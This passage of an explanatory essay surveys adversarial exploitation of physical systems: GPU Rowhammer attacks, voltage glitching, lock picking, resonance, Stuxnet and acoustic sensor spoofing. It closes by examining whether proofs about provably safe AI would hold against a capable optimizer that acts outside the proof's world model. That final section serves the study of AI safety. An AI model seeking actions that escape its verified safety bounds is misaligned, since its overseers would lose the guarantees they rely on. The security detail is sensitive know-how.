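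*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports on 855 days of operation of 1,168 graphics processors (GPUs) in a University of Illinois computing system. It describes double-bit memory errors, which the hardware can detect but not repair, as rare. The average time between errors was more than 30 times as long for the memory as for the rest of the GPU hardware. Failures of all kinds kept each GPU node, a computer with several GPUs, out of service for about seven minutes a day.

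Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, deliberately hammered the memory of one workstation GPU, an NVIDIA RTX A6000, and caused about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error stops everything running on the GPU until someone resets it. Assuming 0.3 hours per reset, they estimate that an attacker could keep a machine out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. The two studies used different GPUs and workloads, so the ratio between seven minutes and 5.5 hours is only a rough guide to how much more downtime deliberate memory errors cause than accidental ones. It probably understates the difference, because the seven minutes include failures from every cause, not only memory errors.

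### Why correcting one error is not enough

Servers usually protect memory with an error-correcting code called SECDED ("single error correction, double error detection"). The code typically adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data. Any two valid codewords differ in at least four bits.

The decoder can therefore repair one flip, but two may leave the bits halfway between two codewords, so it can only report an error. After three, the bits may be one flip away from a wrong codeword. The decoder then flips a fourth bit and passes on the wrong data as corrected. Engineers call this silent data corruption.

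Random bit flips seldom land in the same word of memory. A 16-gigabyte memory contains about 2.1 billion 64-bit words. If 1,000 flips landed at random before anything repaired them, the chance that any two shared a word would be about one in 4,300.

Kim and colleagues counted the vulnerable cells in each word of one of their worst modules. The right-hand column below gives the numbers expected if the module's roughly ten million vulnerable cells were scattered at random over its 268 million words.

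| Vulnerable cells in a word | Words counted | Words expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,709,721 | 9,709,000 |
| 2 | 181,856 | 182,000 |
| 3 | 2,248 | 2,280 |
| 4 | 18 | 21 |

The close agreement shows that the vulnerable cells do not cluster. Some words contain two or three because there are so many vulnerable cells. When flips are scattered at random, the number of words with two flips grows as the square of the total number of flips, so ten times as many flips produce about 100 times as many uncorrectable words.

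An attacker also has to find a word with two or three vulnerable cells only once, because those cells stay in the same places. Whether they flip depends on the stored data as well, since disturbance drains charged cells but does not fill empty ones. The attacker searches for the rare words where the code fails, much as the opponent in the coding problem looks for the nearest wrong codeword.

### Randomness and tracking as defences

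Kim and colleagues proposed a defence in which the memory refreshes a row's neighbours with a small probability each time the row opens. If that probability is 0.1%, the chance that a neighbour goes unrefreshed through 139,000 openings of the row is 0.999 to the power 139,000, or about 10⁻⁶⁰. Knowing how the defence works does not help an attacker who cannot predict the random choices.

The refresh probability has to rise as memory becomes more sensitive. If 4,800 openings are enough to flip a bit, a probability of 0.1% leaves about a 0.8% chance of failure per attempt, and an attacker can try thousands of times. Raising the probability to 1% lowers that chance to about 10⁻²¹, but the memory performs ten times as many extra refreshes.

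For DDR4, memory manufacturers chose a different approach called target row refresh. A circuit inside the chip tracks rows that open unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. According to Hu and colleagues, trackers that use counters follow about 16 rows per bank. This protects against an attacker who hammers one or two rows, but an attacker who opens many rows at once can overload the tracker, so that it misses the rows next to the target. One such attack, TRRespass, caused bit flips in about 30% of the modern DDR4 modules tested.

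Later attackers opened the rows next to the target much more often than the decoys, instead of opening all the rows in their patterns equally often. The Blacksmith attack used this method and produced up to 550,000 flips per gigabyte on DDR4, according to Lin and colleagues' GPUThor paper.

DDR5, the next generation, has improved tracking and error correction inside the chip. Manufacturers do not publish how the tracking works, so outsiders cannot easily judge its strength. In *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem*, Google describes funding two open-source circuit boards that can send precise commands to DDR5 modules, and working with ETH Zurich researchers to study how the tracking responds.

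The Phoenix attack keeps its memory accesses in step with the chip's refreshes and corrects itself when it drifts. On a desktop with an AMD Zen processor and SK Hynix memory, the team used it to gain privileges that its program should not have had. According to Google, this was the first such attack on a standard production desktop with DDR5. The result covers one combination of hardware, and Google was still investigating others. Google concludes that current tracking is not random enough to stop an attacker who has learned how it works, and notes that existing error-correcting codes were not designed for security.

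A stronger measure, refresh management, is already part of the DDR5 and GDDR6 standards. It gives a chip extra time for refreshes when a bank is very busy, but Hu and colleagues cite recent work showing that the memory controllers of DDR5 processors do not use it.

### Counting every activation

A tracker that follows only some rows can miss one that is under attack. The latest DDR5 standard addresses this with per-row activation counting (PRAC), which counts how many times each row opens. When a row's count reaches a set limit, the chip raises an alert, and the memory controller pauses to let the chip refresh the neighbouring rows. Google helped develop the standard and calls it reliable, but says current DDR5 systems lack support for it.

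The right limit on row openings is hard to set because the number needed to flip a bit changes over time. Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoRD*, measured this number 1,000 times for each of 317,985 rows of DDR4 memory on 212 chips. The lowest value on a chip changed over time by at least 21%, and a row that was the weakest in one measurement could rank 213th in another. Someone who tests a chip once and uses the lowest result as the limit may leave up to 12 rows vulnerable to bit flips.

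Olgun and colleagues estimated that if designers relied on one such measurement and a code that corrects single errors, an uncorrectable error could occur as often as once in 14,200 hours, about 20 months. Checking the memory for errors every 65 hours, and applying a much lower limit to any row that had shown a flip, would extend this worst case to about 2,100 years. Both figures come from a statistical model fitted to the chips they tested, and nobody has observed the rare events it predicts.

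A row can also disturb its neighbours by staying open for a long time, an effect called RowPress, which needs far fewer openings. A defence that only counts openings would miss it unless the system also limited how long a row may stay open.

Woo and Saileshwar found that counting also creates a side channel, because the pauses reveal what other programs are doing. Each pause blocks the affected part of memory for at least 350 nanoseconds, and any program using that part can detect the delay. In their simulations, an access during a pause took 545 nanoseconds on average when the system performed one protective operation per alert, and 1,669 nanoseconds when it performed four.

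Suppose the limit is 500 openings and two programs have data in the same row. If one program opens the row once and immediately detects a pause, the other must have already opened it 499 times. Two programs that should not be able to communicate could use these pauses to exchange between 39,000 and 124,000 bits a second. The pauses can also expose secrets. Some older implementations of AES, a widely used encryption method, look up values in tables, and which entries they read depends on the secret key. Woo and Saileshwar recovered bits of such a key after observing fewer than 200 encryptions.

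All of these results come from a simulator, since no PRAC hardware was available to attack. The proposed repair schedules pauses at fixed intervals, whether or not any row is busy, so the pauses carry no information. At a limit of 1,024 openings, this slows the computer by about 3.4%.

### Graphics memory in 2025 and 2026

GPUs use GDDR, a faster type of memory, which at first seemed to resist Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (2025) reported the first bit flips on a GPU, with eight on an A6000 and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. Hu and colleagues then tested 25 GPUs and found nearly all the A6000s vulnerable. By hammering from both sides of the target row, they produced an average of 129 flips per bank.

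Attackers used these flips to take control of a computer by corrupting its page tables. A page table translates the addresses a program uses into physical memory locations, which prevents programs from accessing each other's data. GPUs keep their page tables in the same memory that Rowhammer can disturb. A flip in the right entry makes it point to a different location. If that location contains another page table, the attacker can rewrite the translations and reach any data on the GPU.

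Three research teams did this in 2026. Hu and colleagues went on to read and write all of the host computer's main memory from the GPU. Wan's *GeForge* presents a similar attack that needs a single bit flip and also works on the RTX 3060. Tom's Hardware reports that GeForge caused 1,171 flips on the RTX 3060 and 202 on an A6000 (*New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*). Both attacks can reach main memory only if the computer's IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device may use, is off. It is off by default, according to Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

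Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, removed that condition by taking full control of the computer with the IOMMU switched on. Once they controlled the GPU's memory, they altered data trusted by the GPU's driver, which runs on the main processor with full privileges and is allowed through the IOMMU. In another experiment, they changed one instruction in an NVIDIA software library and cut the accuracy of machine-learning models from as much as 80% to zero.

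GPUBreach still relied on error correction being off. Owners often leave it off because it slows the GPU by up to 10% and takes about 6% of the memory. Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that offered vulnerable GPUs with error correction disabled by default. NVIDIA recommends turning it on, which was an effective defence because there were so few flips per bank.

GPUThor, which several of the same researchers published in September 2026, undermined this advice by producing many more bit flips. The team worked out when the memory's tracking circuit checks for busy rows and concentrated its accesses between those checks. The paper compares the results with those of earlier attacks, all with error correction switched off.

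| Attack | GPU | Bit flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 |

The counts for the earlier attacks come from their own papers, and some differ from other published figures. GDDRHammer's row corresponds to 94.8 flips per bank, while Hu and colleagues report an average of 129. This difference is small compared with GPUThor's increase.

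With this many flips, error correction starts to fail. The GPU uses one check byte for every 16 bytes of data, which is enough to correct one flip. Across four banks on each of four GPU models, GPUThor produced 387 blocks of this size with two flips and two blocks with three. Based on the average counts per bank, randomly placed flips would give about 335 blocks with two, close to the number observed. The expected number of double flips grows with the square of the number of flips. GPUThor produced about 7,000 times as many flips on the A6000 as GPUHammer, so chance alone should give it about 50 million times as many double flips.

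Attackers could exploit even detected errors. When the A6000's error correction finds two flips that it cannot repair, the GPU shuts down every program, but only after about ten milliseconds, and programs can use the corrupted data until then. Lin and colleagues took over the host computer in under one millisecond when its IOMMU was off. With a rarer three-flip error, which the hardware recorded as a successful repair, they could do it with the IOMMU on. The description "two flips are detected" was true, but it omitted the delay before the GPU shuts programs down.

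GPUThor caused no flips on the newer GDDR6 cards, GDDR6X cards or HBM cards that the team tested. HBM is the stacked memory used in most data-centre GPUs. Those chips may be better protected, or it may be that nobody has worked out their tracking yet. In a little over a year, hammering on the A6000 went from eight known flips to full control with error correction on, so finding no flips under one set of patterns is weak evidence of safety.

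### Voltage, clock and timing

An attacker can also push a circuit outside the conditions its designers assumed by directly changing its power supply or clock, which Rowhammer does not alter.

A processor running at 3 gigahertz has 333 picoseconds between clock ticks. Suppose its slowest chain of gates needs 300. Lowering the supply voltage makes gates switch more slowly, and if they take 12% longer, the chain needs 336 picoseconds, so the next tick stores its output before it is ready. Raising the clock frequency by 12% has the same effect, because it leaves only 298 picoseconds between ticks. Short natural dips in the supply voltage are usually too small or too badly timed to cause an error, but an attacker can choose a dip's size and timing.

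The Plundervolt attack, made public in December 2019, used software to lower the supply voltage of Intel processors just enough to make some multiplications come out wrong while the rest of the machine kept running. The errors occurred inside a protected region of the processor designed to keep its secrets even from the operating system, and the researchers used them to recover complete encryption keys. The attack needed administrator privileges, which would normally make it pointless, but the protected region is meant to be secure against administrators too.

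GPUThor uses a side channel to detect when error correction has repaired a bit flip, because each repair reveals a vulnerable cell. Programs cannot see the repair directly, since they receive correct data, but the GPU also reports each repair to the main processor, which delays the running program. The program took 4.5 milliseconds without a repair and 7.6 milliseconds with one.

### How much of this happens outside laboratories

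The Rowhammer attacks described here are difficult to carry out. All of them require running code on the target machine, although none requires physical access. The attacker also has to learn how a particular chip arranges and protects its rows. Google says that current defences make attacks harder because getting past them requires this kind of detailed knowledge. With error correction on, GPUThor's search for usable flips takes about four days on an A6000, and GPUThor assumes that the attacker has sole use of the GPU.

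TechSpot's *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control* states that nobody has reported Rowhammer in use outside research. That fits what Anderson and Needham found in banking, where criminals exploited simple design blunders and had little reason to try anything harder. Stolen passwords and ordinary software bugs are still easier to use than Rowhammer, so the practical risk for most users is probably low today.

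But the lack of reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because these attacks leave few traces. A machine without error correction keeps no record of flips. On the A6000, a counter records repairs but becomes unreliable after a few thousand. The GPU replaces a faulty row only after a detected uncorrectable error, so a three-flip error that it wrongly treats as repaired does not trigger a replacement.

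The effort required is also falling quickly. A complete takeover of an A6000 without error correction took 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's access patterns, nearly all of it spent searching for a usable bit flip, but only 1.1 minutes with GPUThor's. Hu and colleagues and the GPUBreach team have published their code, so later attackers don't have to repeat all of the research. Attackers can also get the access they need by renting time on a vulnerable cloud GPU.

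GPUThor warns that dishonest owners could use its method of inducing memory errors to claim free replacement GPUs. NVIDIA's policy lets customers return a GPU as defective once it runs out of spare rows to replace faulty ones, which happens after nine uncorrectable errors in one bank. The method brought the A6000 to that point within 18 hours.

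## Locks, rotors and structures under deliberate forcing

Like memory cells, mechanical parts have properties that the designer's description omits. The parts never fit together exactly, they keep moving after a blow, and they have natural frequencies of vibration. A lock picker, a saboteur or someone with a loudspeaker can exploit these properties.

### A lock made of perfect parts

The pin-tumbler lock is the most common door lock in the United States. It opens when a cylinder called the plug turns inside a fixed shell. A row of holes runs from the shell into the plug, and each hole contains a stack of pins that a spring pushes down. Each stack has a cut, a flat joint between a lower and an upper pin. A stack stops the plug from turning unless its cut lies on the shear line, the boundary between plug and shell. The key's notches lift each stack by a set amount.

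Let *c*ᵢ be the height at which the cut of stack *i* reaches the shear line, and *h*ᵢ the height to which something has lifted it. The designer's abstraction is a single rule:

the plug turns if and only if *h*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ for every stack *i*

A lock with six pin stacks and ten possible heights for each has a million different keys. Typical commercial locks have between several thousand and several million (Blaze 2002, *Cryptology and Physical Security*). A key cut at random almost never opens the door, so the lock has good passive robustness against strangers' keys.

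*Notes on Picking Pin Tumbler Locks* (Blaze, 2003) compares an ideal lock with a real one. In the ideal lock, the holes line up perfectly and all the pins have the same diameter. If someone tries to turn the plug without a key, every stack blocks it at the same angle and takes an equal share of the force. Lifting one stack to its correct height achieves nothing, because the others still hold the plug in the same place and the spring pushes the lifted stack back down. To open the lock, a person would have to lift all six stacks to their correct heights at once, as the right key does.

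Real holes are slightly out of line, sometimes by as little as a ten-thousandth of an inch (2.5 micrometres), which corresponds to about 0.02 degrees of rotation on a plug half an inch across. When someone turns the plug gently, it stops against the most misaligned stack alone. Once that stack's cut reaches the shear line, the plug turns a little further and traps the upper pin above it. The next most misaligned stack then blocks the plug, and the process repeats.

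Because of the misalignment, a lock picker can feel which stack is blocking the plug, and each correct setting stays in place while the picker works on the next. The abstract rule omits both effects. With ten heights per stack, finding six settings separately takes at most 60 trials, compared with up to a million when all six must be right at once.

More precise manufacturing makes picking harder but cannot rule it out. A lock has no equivalent of the noise margin that lets a logic gate ignore small errors. If the parts are rigid, any difference in alignment, however small, leaves one pin stack blocking the plug before the others. Some manufacturers fit pins with a thin waist, which catch too early and make the lock falsely seem open. According to Blaze, a skilled picker can learn to recognise and overcome these pins.

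Picking a lock depends on imperfect manufacture, but Blaze describes a weakness that perfect parts would not remove. In many buildings a master key opens every door, and each lock also has its own key. Locksmiths usually arrange this by giving each pin stack two cuts, one for each key. The stacks work independently, so the lock also opens for any key that matches either cut in each stack. With five stacks, it accepts 2⁵ = 32 different keys.

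Someone who has one ordinary key can therefore search for the master key one position at a time, observing only whether each trial key opens the door. For *P* stacks with *D* heights each, this takes at most *P*(*D* − 1) trials, or 54 in the example above, instead of up to a million. The designer's rule correctly predicts the result of every trial, but the set of keys it allows is flawed.

### Momentum between pins

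The rule also assumes that the pins stay where the key puts them. If something strikes a lower pin from below, the upper pin can jump away from it, as a billiard ball does when the cue ball hits it. For a perfectly elastic collision, a lower pin of mass *m*₁ moving at speed *u* leaves the two pins with the speeds

lower: *u*(*m*₁ − *m*₂)/(*m*₁ + *m*₂)  upper: 2*um*₁/(*m*₁ + *m*₂)

where *m*₂ is the mass of the upper pin. If the masses are equal, the lower pin stops and the upper pin moves off at the full speed *u*. A gap opens between them for a moment. If the gaps in all the stacks span the shear line at the same time, a light turning force is enough to move the plug. According to Blaze, this is how bump keys and the mechanical devices called pick guns work.

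Perfect parts do not protect a lock against attacks that strike the pins, because well-made rigid pins transfer momentum at least as well as poorly made ones. Even for an ideal lock, the claim that only the right key opens it also requires that the pins move slowly enough to stay in contact.

The steel bar can be described as rigid again after a hammer blow, but a lock that fails for a fraction of a second leaves the door open, because the upper pins cannot fall back into their holes once the plug has turned.

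Blaze cautions that picking is rarely the fastest or easiest way into a building. It takes practice and unusual tools, and burglars usually prefer to obtain a key or break in. A lock that a specialist can pick may still be adequate for a house, because a burglar could break a window instead.

### Small pushes at the right frequency

A rigid description also fails when a force repeats at the structure's natural frequency. The simplest model has a mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*, with friction *c*:

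*m* *x*″ + *c* *x*′ + *k* *x* = *F* cos(ω*t*)

where *x* is the displacement, and the marks denote its rates of change. A constant force *F* moves the mass by *F*/*k*. Left alone after a push, the mass swings at the natural frequency ω₀ = √(*k*/*m*). The damping ratio ζ = *c*/(2√(*km*)) measures how fast the swing dies away. It may be around 0.01 for a lightly damped metal structure.

When the force alternates at ω₀, it ends up pushing in the direction of motion throughout each cycle, so it always adds energy. For a swing of size *X*, the force adds π*FX* per cycle and friction removes π*c*ω₀*X*². The swing grows until the two are equal:

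*X* = *F*/(*c*ω₀) = (*F*/*k*) · 1/(2ζ)

At 1% damping, a structure forced at its natural frequency eventually swings 50 times as far as it would move under a constant force of the same size. After *n* cycles the swing has reached a fraction 1 − exp(−2πζ*n*) of its final size, where ζ is the damping ratio, so it reaches half after 11 cycles and 90% after 37.

At the steel bar's natural frequency of 41 hertz, 37 cycles take less than a second. If the bar has 1% damping, a 100-newton force alternating at that frequency moves the tip by about 16 millimetres each way, compared with 0.3 millimetres under a constant 100 newtons, and brings the steel near the joint to roughly its yield stress. A constant load would have to be about 5,200 newtons to do that, so the opponent can reach the same stress by timing a small force instead of applying a larger one.

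A random force with the same average power does far less. Suppose it is spread evenly over all frequencies from 0 to *B* = 1,000 hertz. The bar responds strongly only to a band about πζ*f*₀ wide, where *f*₀ is the natural frequency in hertz, and here that is 1.3 hertz. The typical displacement is smaller than under the resonant force by a factor of

√( *B* / (πζ*f*₀) ) ≈ 28

This puts the tip's root-mean-square displacement at about 0.4 millimetres, compared with 11 millimetres for the resonant force. Lower damping increases the advantage of choosing the frequency.

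### Designing for the worst possible earthquake

Earthquake engineers have debated whether to design for random forces or for the worst ones. In *Model-Free Design of Aseismic Structures*, Drenick (1970) proposed dropping the usual probabilistic model of ground motion and designing each structure for the motion that would harm it most. He assumed that the structure responds linearly, that the motion's energy has a known upper limit, and that peak response measures the harm.

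Under these assumptions, one can calculate the worst motion exactly. Let *h*(*t*) be the structure's response at time *t* after a single sharp kick. The response at time *T* to a ground acceleration *x* adds up the responses to all the earlier kicks:

*y*(*T*) = ∫ *x*(τ) *h*(*T* − τ) dτ

For a given total ∫*x*² dτ, the response at time *T* is largest when the input *x*(τ) is proportional to *h*(*T* − τ), the response to a kick reversed in time. After a kick, a building swings strongly at first and then more and more weakly, so its worst earthquake begins faintly, at the building's own frequency, and grows until the final moment.

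A ground motion lasting 20 seconds, with frequencies up to 25 hertz, takes about 2 × 25 × 20 = 1,000 numbers to describe. The most harmful motion, the structure's impulse response reversed in time, is one direction in this 1,000-dimensional space. A random motion of equal energy typically produces 1/√1,000, or about 3%, of the worst response at any given moment. Its peak over the whole 20 seconds is perhaps a tenth of the worst. The same geometry explains why deliberately chosen changes to pictures fool image classifiers.

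Real earthquakes are not spread evenly over these dimensions, so they come closer to the worst case than evenly spread motions would. According to *Aseismic Design by Way of Critical Excitation* (1973), the worst motions produce responses only twice as severe as some recorded motions do.

Drenick's *Minimax Procedures for Specifying Earthquake Motion* (1976) reports that many of the ground motions allowed by an energy limit alone are unlike any ever recorded, and that the worst motion for a structure is often one of these. An appendix on chimneys, written with Wang and colleagues, finds that designs based on the worst motion are "much too conservative to be useful", because real ground motions do not match a structure's frequencies as precisely as the worst motion does.

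Drenick's remedy was to restrict the set of possible motions. He took a collection of recorded earthquakes, allowed any weighted sum of them, and replaced the calculated worst motion with the sum closest to it. He and his colleagues applied this method to four high-rise buildings, a hospital pavilion, two nuclear facilities and a tall chimney. They found that the pavilion, part of the Olive View Hospital in California, could not survive shaking as intense as that of the 1940 El Centro earthquake. The pavilion had collapsed in the 1971 San Fernando earthquake, though the shaking there may have been stronger than El Centro's. They also found a building at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory too weak, and the laboratory's management had independently decided to strengthen it.

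These checks are encouraging but few, and the hospital had fallen before anyone analysed it. The restricted method also weakens the guarantee. In the chimney study, the ratio of the restricted worst response to the response from an actual motion of the same intensity ranged from 0.93 to 1.3, so at least one actual motion was slightly more harmful than the supposed worst case.

Drenick had good reason not to rely on probabilities alone. As Takewaki recounts in *Towards narrowing unexpected issues in future earthquakes*, Drenick argued that calculating a very small chance of failure requires knowing the tails of the distribution of ground motions, where data are scarce. The same difficulty applies to noise margins.

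Natural shaking can also come close to a deliberately chosen motion. During the 2011 Tohoku earthquake, a very tall building on Osaka Bay, far from the epicentre, resonated with the ground for eight cycles. Takewaki estimates the natural period of the ground there at 6.4 seconds, based on a soft layer 1.6 kilometres deep that carries waves at one kilometre per second. The layer filtered the shaking to a frequency that happened to match the building's. In eight cycles, a building with 1% damping would reach about 40% of its full resonant swing, or 20 times the displacement that the same acceleration would cause if applied slowly.

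Takewaki calculates an upper bound on the energy a building absorbs in an earthquake by assuming that the shaking is concentrated around the building's natural frequency. Most ground motions are less concentrated than that. The bound is fairly close to the actual energy for recordings with one dominant period, but much larger for the 2011 recording from Shinjuku in Tokyo, which contained many periods. He recommends the worst-case approach for nuclear plants, very tall buildings and hospitals, even though it builds in a large safety factor.

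Critics can fairly call the method too conservative for earthquakes, because nobody aims an earthquake at a particular building. That objection is much weaker when an opponent can choose the motion, since a machine with a motor and a programmable controller can produce forces that no earthquake would.

### Centrifuges and motion sensors

Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of deliberate forcing outside a laboratory. It took control of equipment that set the speed of uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. The computer security company Symantec and the control-systems specialist Ralph Langner analysed the code in detail.

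The centrifuges' thin rotors normally spun at about 1,064 revolutions a second. The software once raised the speed to 1,410 for 15 minutes. Stress in a spinning cylinder grows with the square of its speed, so this increased the stress by about 76%. Weeks later, the software slowed the rotors to 2 revolutions a second and then returned them to normal speed.

Slowing a rotor down can damage it because of resonance. No rotor is perfectly balanced, so each revolution pushes it sideways. At certain speeds, called critical speeds, the number of revolutions per second equals one of the rotor's natural frequencies. The pushes then arrive in step with the rotor's bending, and the vibration builds up. The rotors at Natanz normally ran above several critical speeds and had to pass through each one whenever they started or stopped. Langner points out that a rotor can break each time it does so. Operators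 would try to pass through these speeds rarely and quickly, but the software made the rotors do so again whenever the attackers wanted.

The motor drives worked as designed and produced the frequencies the controller commanded. The operators' abstraction was that the rotors ran at the speed they had set, and it failed because someone had changed the commands. An older version of Stuxnet, which attacked the centrifuges by raising the gas pressure, recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them, so the operators saw nothing unusual.

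Nobody has published a reliable count of the damaged centrifuges. International inspectors' records suggest that Iran replaced about 1,000 around the start of 2010. This model often broke in normal use, so some of the 1,000 would have failed anyway. The records don't distinguish machines damaged by excess speed from those damaged at critical speeds.

A laboratory attack on motion sensors gives cleaner evidence about resonance. Phones, drones and fitness trackers measure acceleration with a tiny mass on springs, etched into a silicon chip. When the device accelerates, the mass lags behind, and the chip converts this displacement into a number that the software treats as the device's acceleration. Trippel and colleagues (2017) used sound to move the mass while the device stayed still.

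A tone at the natural frequency of the mass, usually several thousand hertz, makes it swing widely. The swing should do no harm, because it averages to zero and a filter should remove it. But the chip reads the displacement at fixed intervals. If it takes *F*ₛ readings a second and the tone has frequency *f*, reading number *n* is

*A* cos(2π*fn*/*F*ₛ + φ)

where *A* is the size of the swing and φ depends on when the tone started. If *f* is a whole multiple of *F*ₛ, for example 5,000 hertz with 1,000 readings a second, then the mass is at the same point of its swing at every reading. Each reading is *A* cos φ, which the software cannot distinguish from a steady acceleration. A slightly different frequency produces a slow, regular change instead. In other chips, the amplifier cuts off the top and bottom of a large swing unequally, which leaves an average other than zero.

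Trippel and colleagues tested 20 models of accelerometer from five manufacturers. Sound could bias the readings of 75% of the models and more fully control those of 65%. With a five-dollar loudspeaker, they made a fitness tracker count false steps. They also steered a toy car by playing a music file on the phone whose accelerometer controlled the car.

Ordinary noise rarely causes these errors because the loudspeaker has to be close and the tone has to suit the particular chip. The researchers propose software defences that include taking readings at random intervals. Like scrambling the bits of a code, this relies on unpredictability. The mass still swings, but an opponent who cannot predict when the sensor will take a reading cannot keep the tone in step with it.

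### A lock that comes with a proof

In 2024 Ben Goldhaber and Steve Omohundro, who both contributed to the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, published a list of projects to develop provably safe technology. One was a "provably unpickable mechanical lock". Engineers would simulate lock designs and the ways of picking them, and computers would verify human designs and generate new unpickable ones.

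An ordinary pin-tumbler lock could not pass such a test. A model in which all the pins line up exactly would yield a valid proof that nobody can pick the lock, but it would be unsound because real pins never line up exactly. An over-approximation that allows any misalignment up to some tolerance, however small, would include the behaviour that pickers exploit. A lock would therefore need a different mechanism to be proven unpickable.

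Omohundro proposed physically separating the part of the lock that senses the key's pattern from the part that checks it. In today's locks the same pins do both, so someone who pushes on a pin can feel whether it is in the right place. In his design, the parts an attacker can reach would give no information about the correct key.

A lock could copy the heights of the key, close off the keyway, and only then compare the copy with the correct pattern. The attacker would learn only whether the lock opened. At ten seconds per key, finding the right one among a million would take an average of 58 days. This design would come close to the ideal lock without needing perfect parts. But the separation would not help in a building with master keys like those Blaze describes, because his search uses only whether the lock opened. A proof of the lock's security would also have to cover blows to the whole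 door, vibration, and anything else that could move the checking parts from outside.

Participants in the online discussion of the proposal disagreed about what counts as picking a lock. One asked whether a key-shaped device with adjustable heights and pressure sensors would count. Omohundro replied that any formal security claim is relative to a class of attackers, and that for the most secure infrastructure this class should include any agent that obeys the laws of physics. Another participant suggested counting a non-destructive device that works in a way no locksmith expects, but not a robot arm that takes the owner's key from a pocket. A third argued that finding an adequate definition is a large part of the work and could not be settled beforehand.

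A more workable definition of picking would leave the tool open and limit what the attacker can apply, such as forces of a certain size through the keyway and vibrations below a certain strength. As with whifnium, a list of known tools omits the ones nobody has invented yet. Allowing "anything that obeys the laws of physics" would include drills and explosives, which no lock can resist.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined an invitation to co-author the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, predicted that nobody would attempt the lock, or that its design or manufacture would fail, or that someone would pick it. He and Goldhaber agreed that the lock was a compact test of much of the larger programme, and in August 2024 Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 on his prediction against Goldhaber's $1,000.

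| Date | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | No formally verified design, or a design without a proof that nobody can mechanically pick it, or fewer than three consistent physical copies | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
| End of 2027 | Experts have made credible attempts to pick the lock and failed | Goldhaber wins |
| End of 2027 | Somebody has picked the lock | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
| End of 2027 | Nobody has made a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks | Each gives half of his stake to charity |

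They also agreed that the design must allow at least 1,000 different unpickable keys, and that people trying to pick the lock may study the design in advance. Hatfield-Dodds explained that if the design were secret, failed attempts would only show that nobody had found its weakness yet. An agreed arbiter would settle disputes, including whether the definition of picking was adequate.

At these stakes, Goldhaber breaks even if his chance of winning is about 9%. He later wrote that his estimate had fallen below 10% because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months, and none had. He did not concede because he was unsure how much AI systems might speed up the work. As of October 2026, the bet is still formally open, with less than three months to the first deadline. Nobody appears to have published a verified design or built three copies.

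If Hatfield-Dodds wins at the first deadline, the result will be weak evidence about whether such a lock is possible, because it may only mean that nobody tried to design one. Omohundro, who declined to bet, had said only that such projects should happen, not that they would. The result would also leave open whether a proof about the lock's mechanism would survive an expert with an unfamiliar tool. Only the second stage of the bet would test that, and it can't take place without a lock.

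## What a proof about an abstract model shows against a capable optimizer

The lock in Hatfield-Dodds and Goldhaber's bet is a small test of a larger plan to prove mathematically that powerful AI systems will not cause serious harm. Such a proof applies to a model of the AI system and its surroundings, so its value in practice depends on whether the system can act in ways the model leaves out.

### Proposals to verify AI systems

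*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) relies on the fact that a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. One checker that handles any proof in mainstream mathematics is only 300 lines long. An AI system that nobody understands or trusts could therefore write a program and a proof that the program meets a specification chosen by people. A small, trusted checker would then accept or reject the proof, and the system could not prove a false theorem however intelligent it was.

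They want to extend this to machines through "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks a proof before it allows a physical action. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory synthesise its DNA and spread it with drones. Under the plan, the synthesis machine would not run and the drones would not fly without proofs of safety. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said he wants harm to be impossible under the laws of physics, a stricter standard than persuading a judge.

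A 2024 post by Goldhaber and Omohundro, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, describes this plan as part of the broader family that Dalrymple and colleagues call Guaranteed Safe AI. Systems in this family have three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, relative to the world model. Without a world model, a verifier could check which outputs the system gives to which inputs, but not how those outputs affect people.

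The definition also calls for a world model that includes every potential future effect that matters to the specification and over-approximates these effects "if feasible". A model that over-approximated all of them would be a sound abstraction, and proofs about it would carry over to the world. But because of the "if feasible" qualifier, a system can meet the definition without a sound model. The designers also have to know which effects matter. Jaynes's first experimenter, who did not know about whifnium, would have thought pressure, volume and temperature were a complete list.

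Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would give. A machine-learned simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws rank higher still. The top level needs no model, because the specification holds in every possible world. A single system could mix these levels, with strong models of its sensors and weaker ones of people and society.

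### Five steps from a proof to the world

The case against relying on such a proof has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A proof about a model covers the behaviours of that model.
2. The model matches the world only under its validity conditions.
3. Some actions available to the AI system lead outside those conditions.
4. A capable optimizer can find such actions, and may score better by taking them.
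5. The proven bound therefore need not hold in the world.

This conclusion is weaker than a prediction that the bound will fail. It also depends on the system, because the third and fourth premises are claims about what the system can reach and what its search rewards. Supporters of verification accept the fourth premise and use it in their own argument. Most of the dispute is about the second and third premises.

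### What the proof covers

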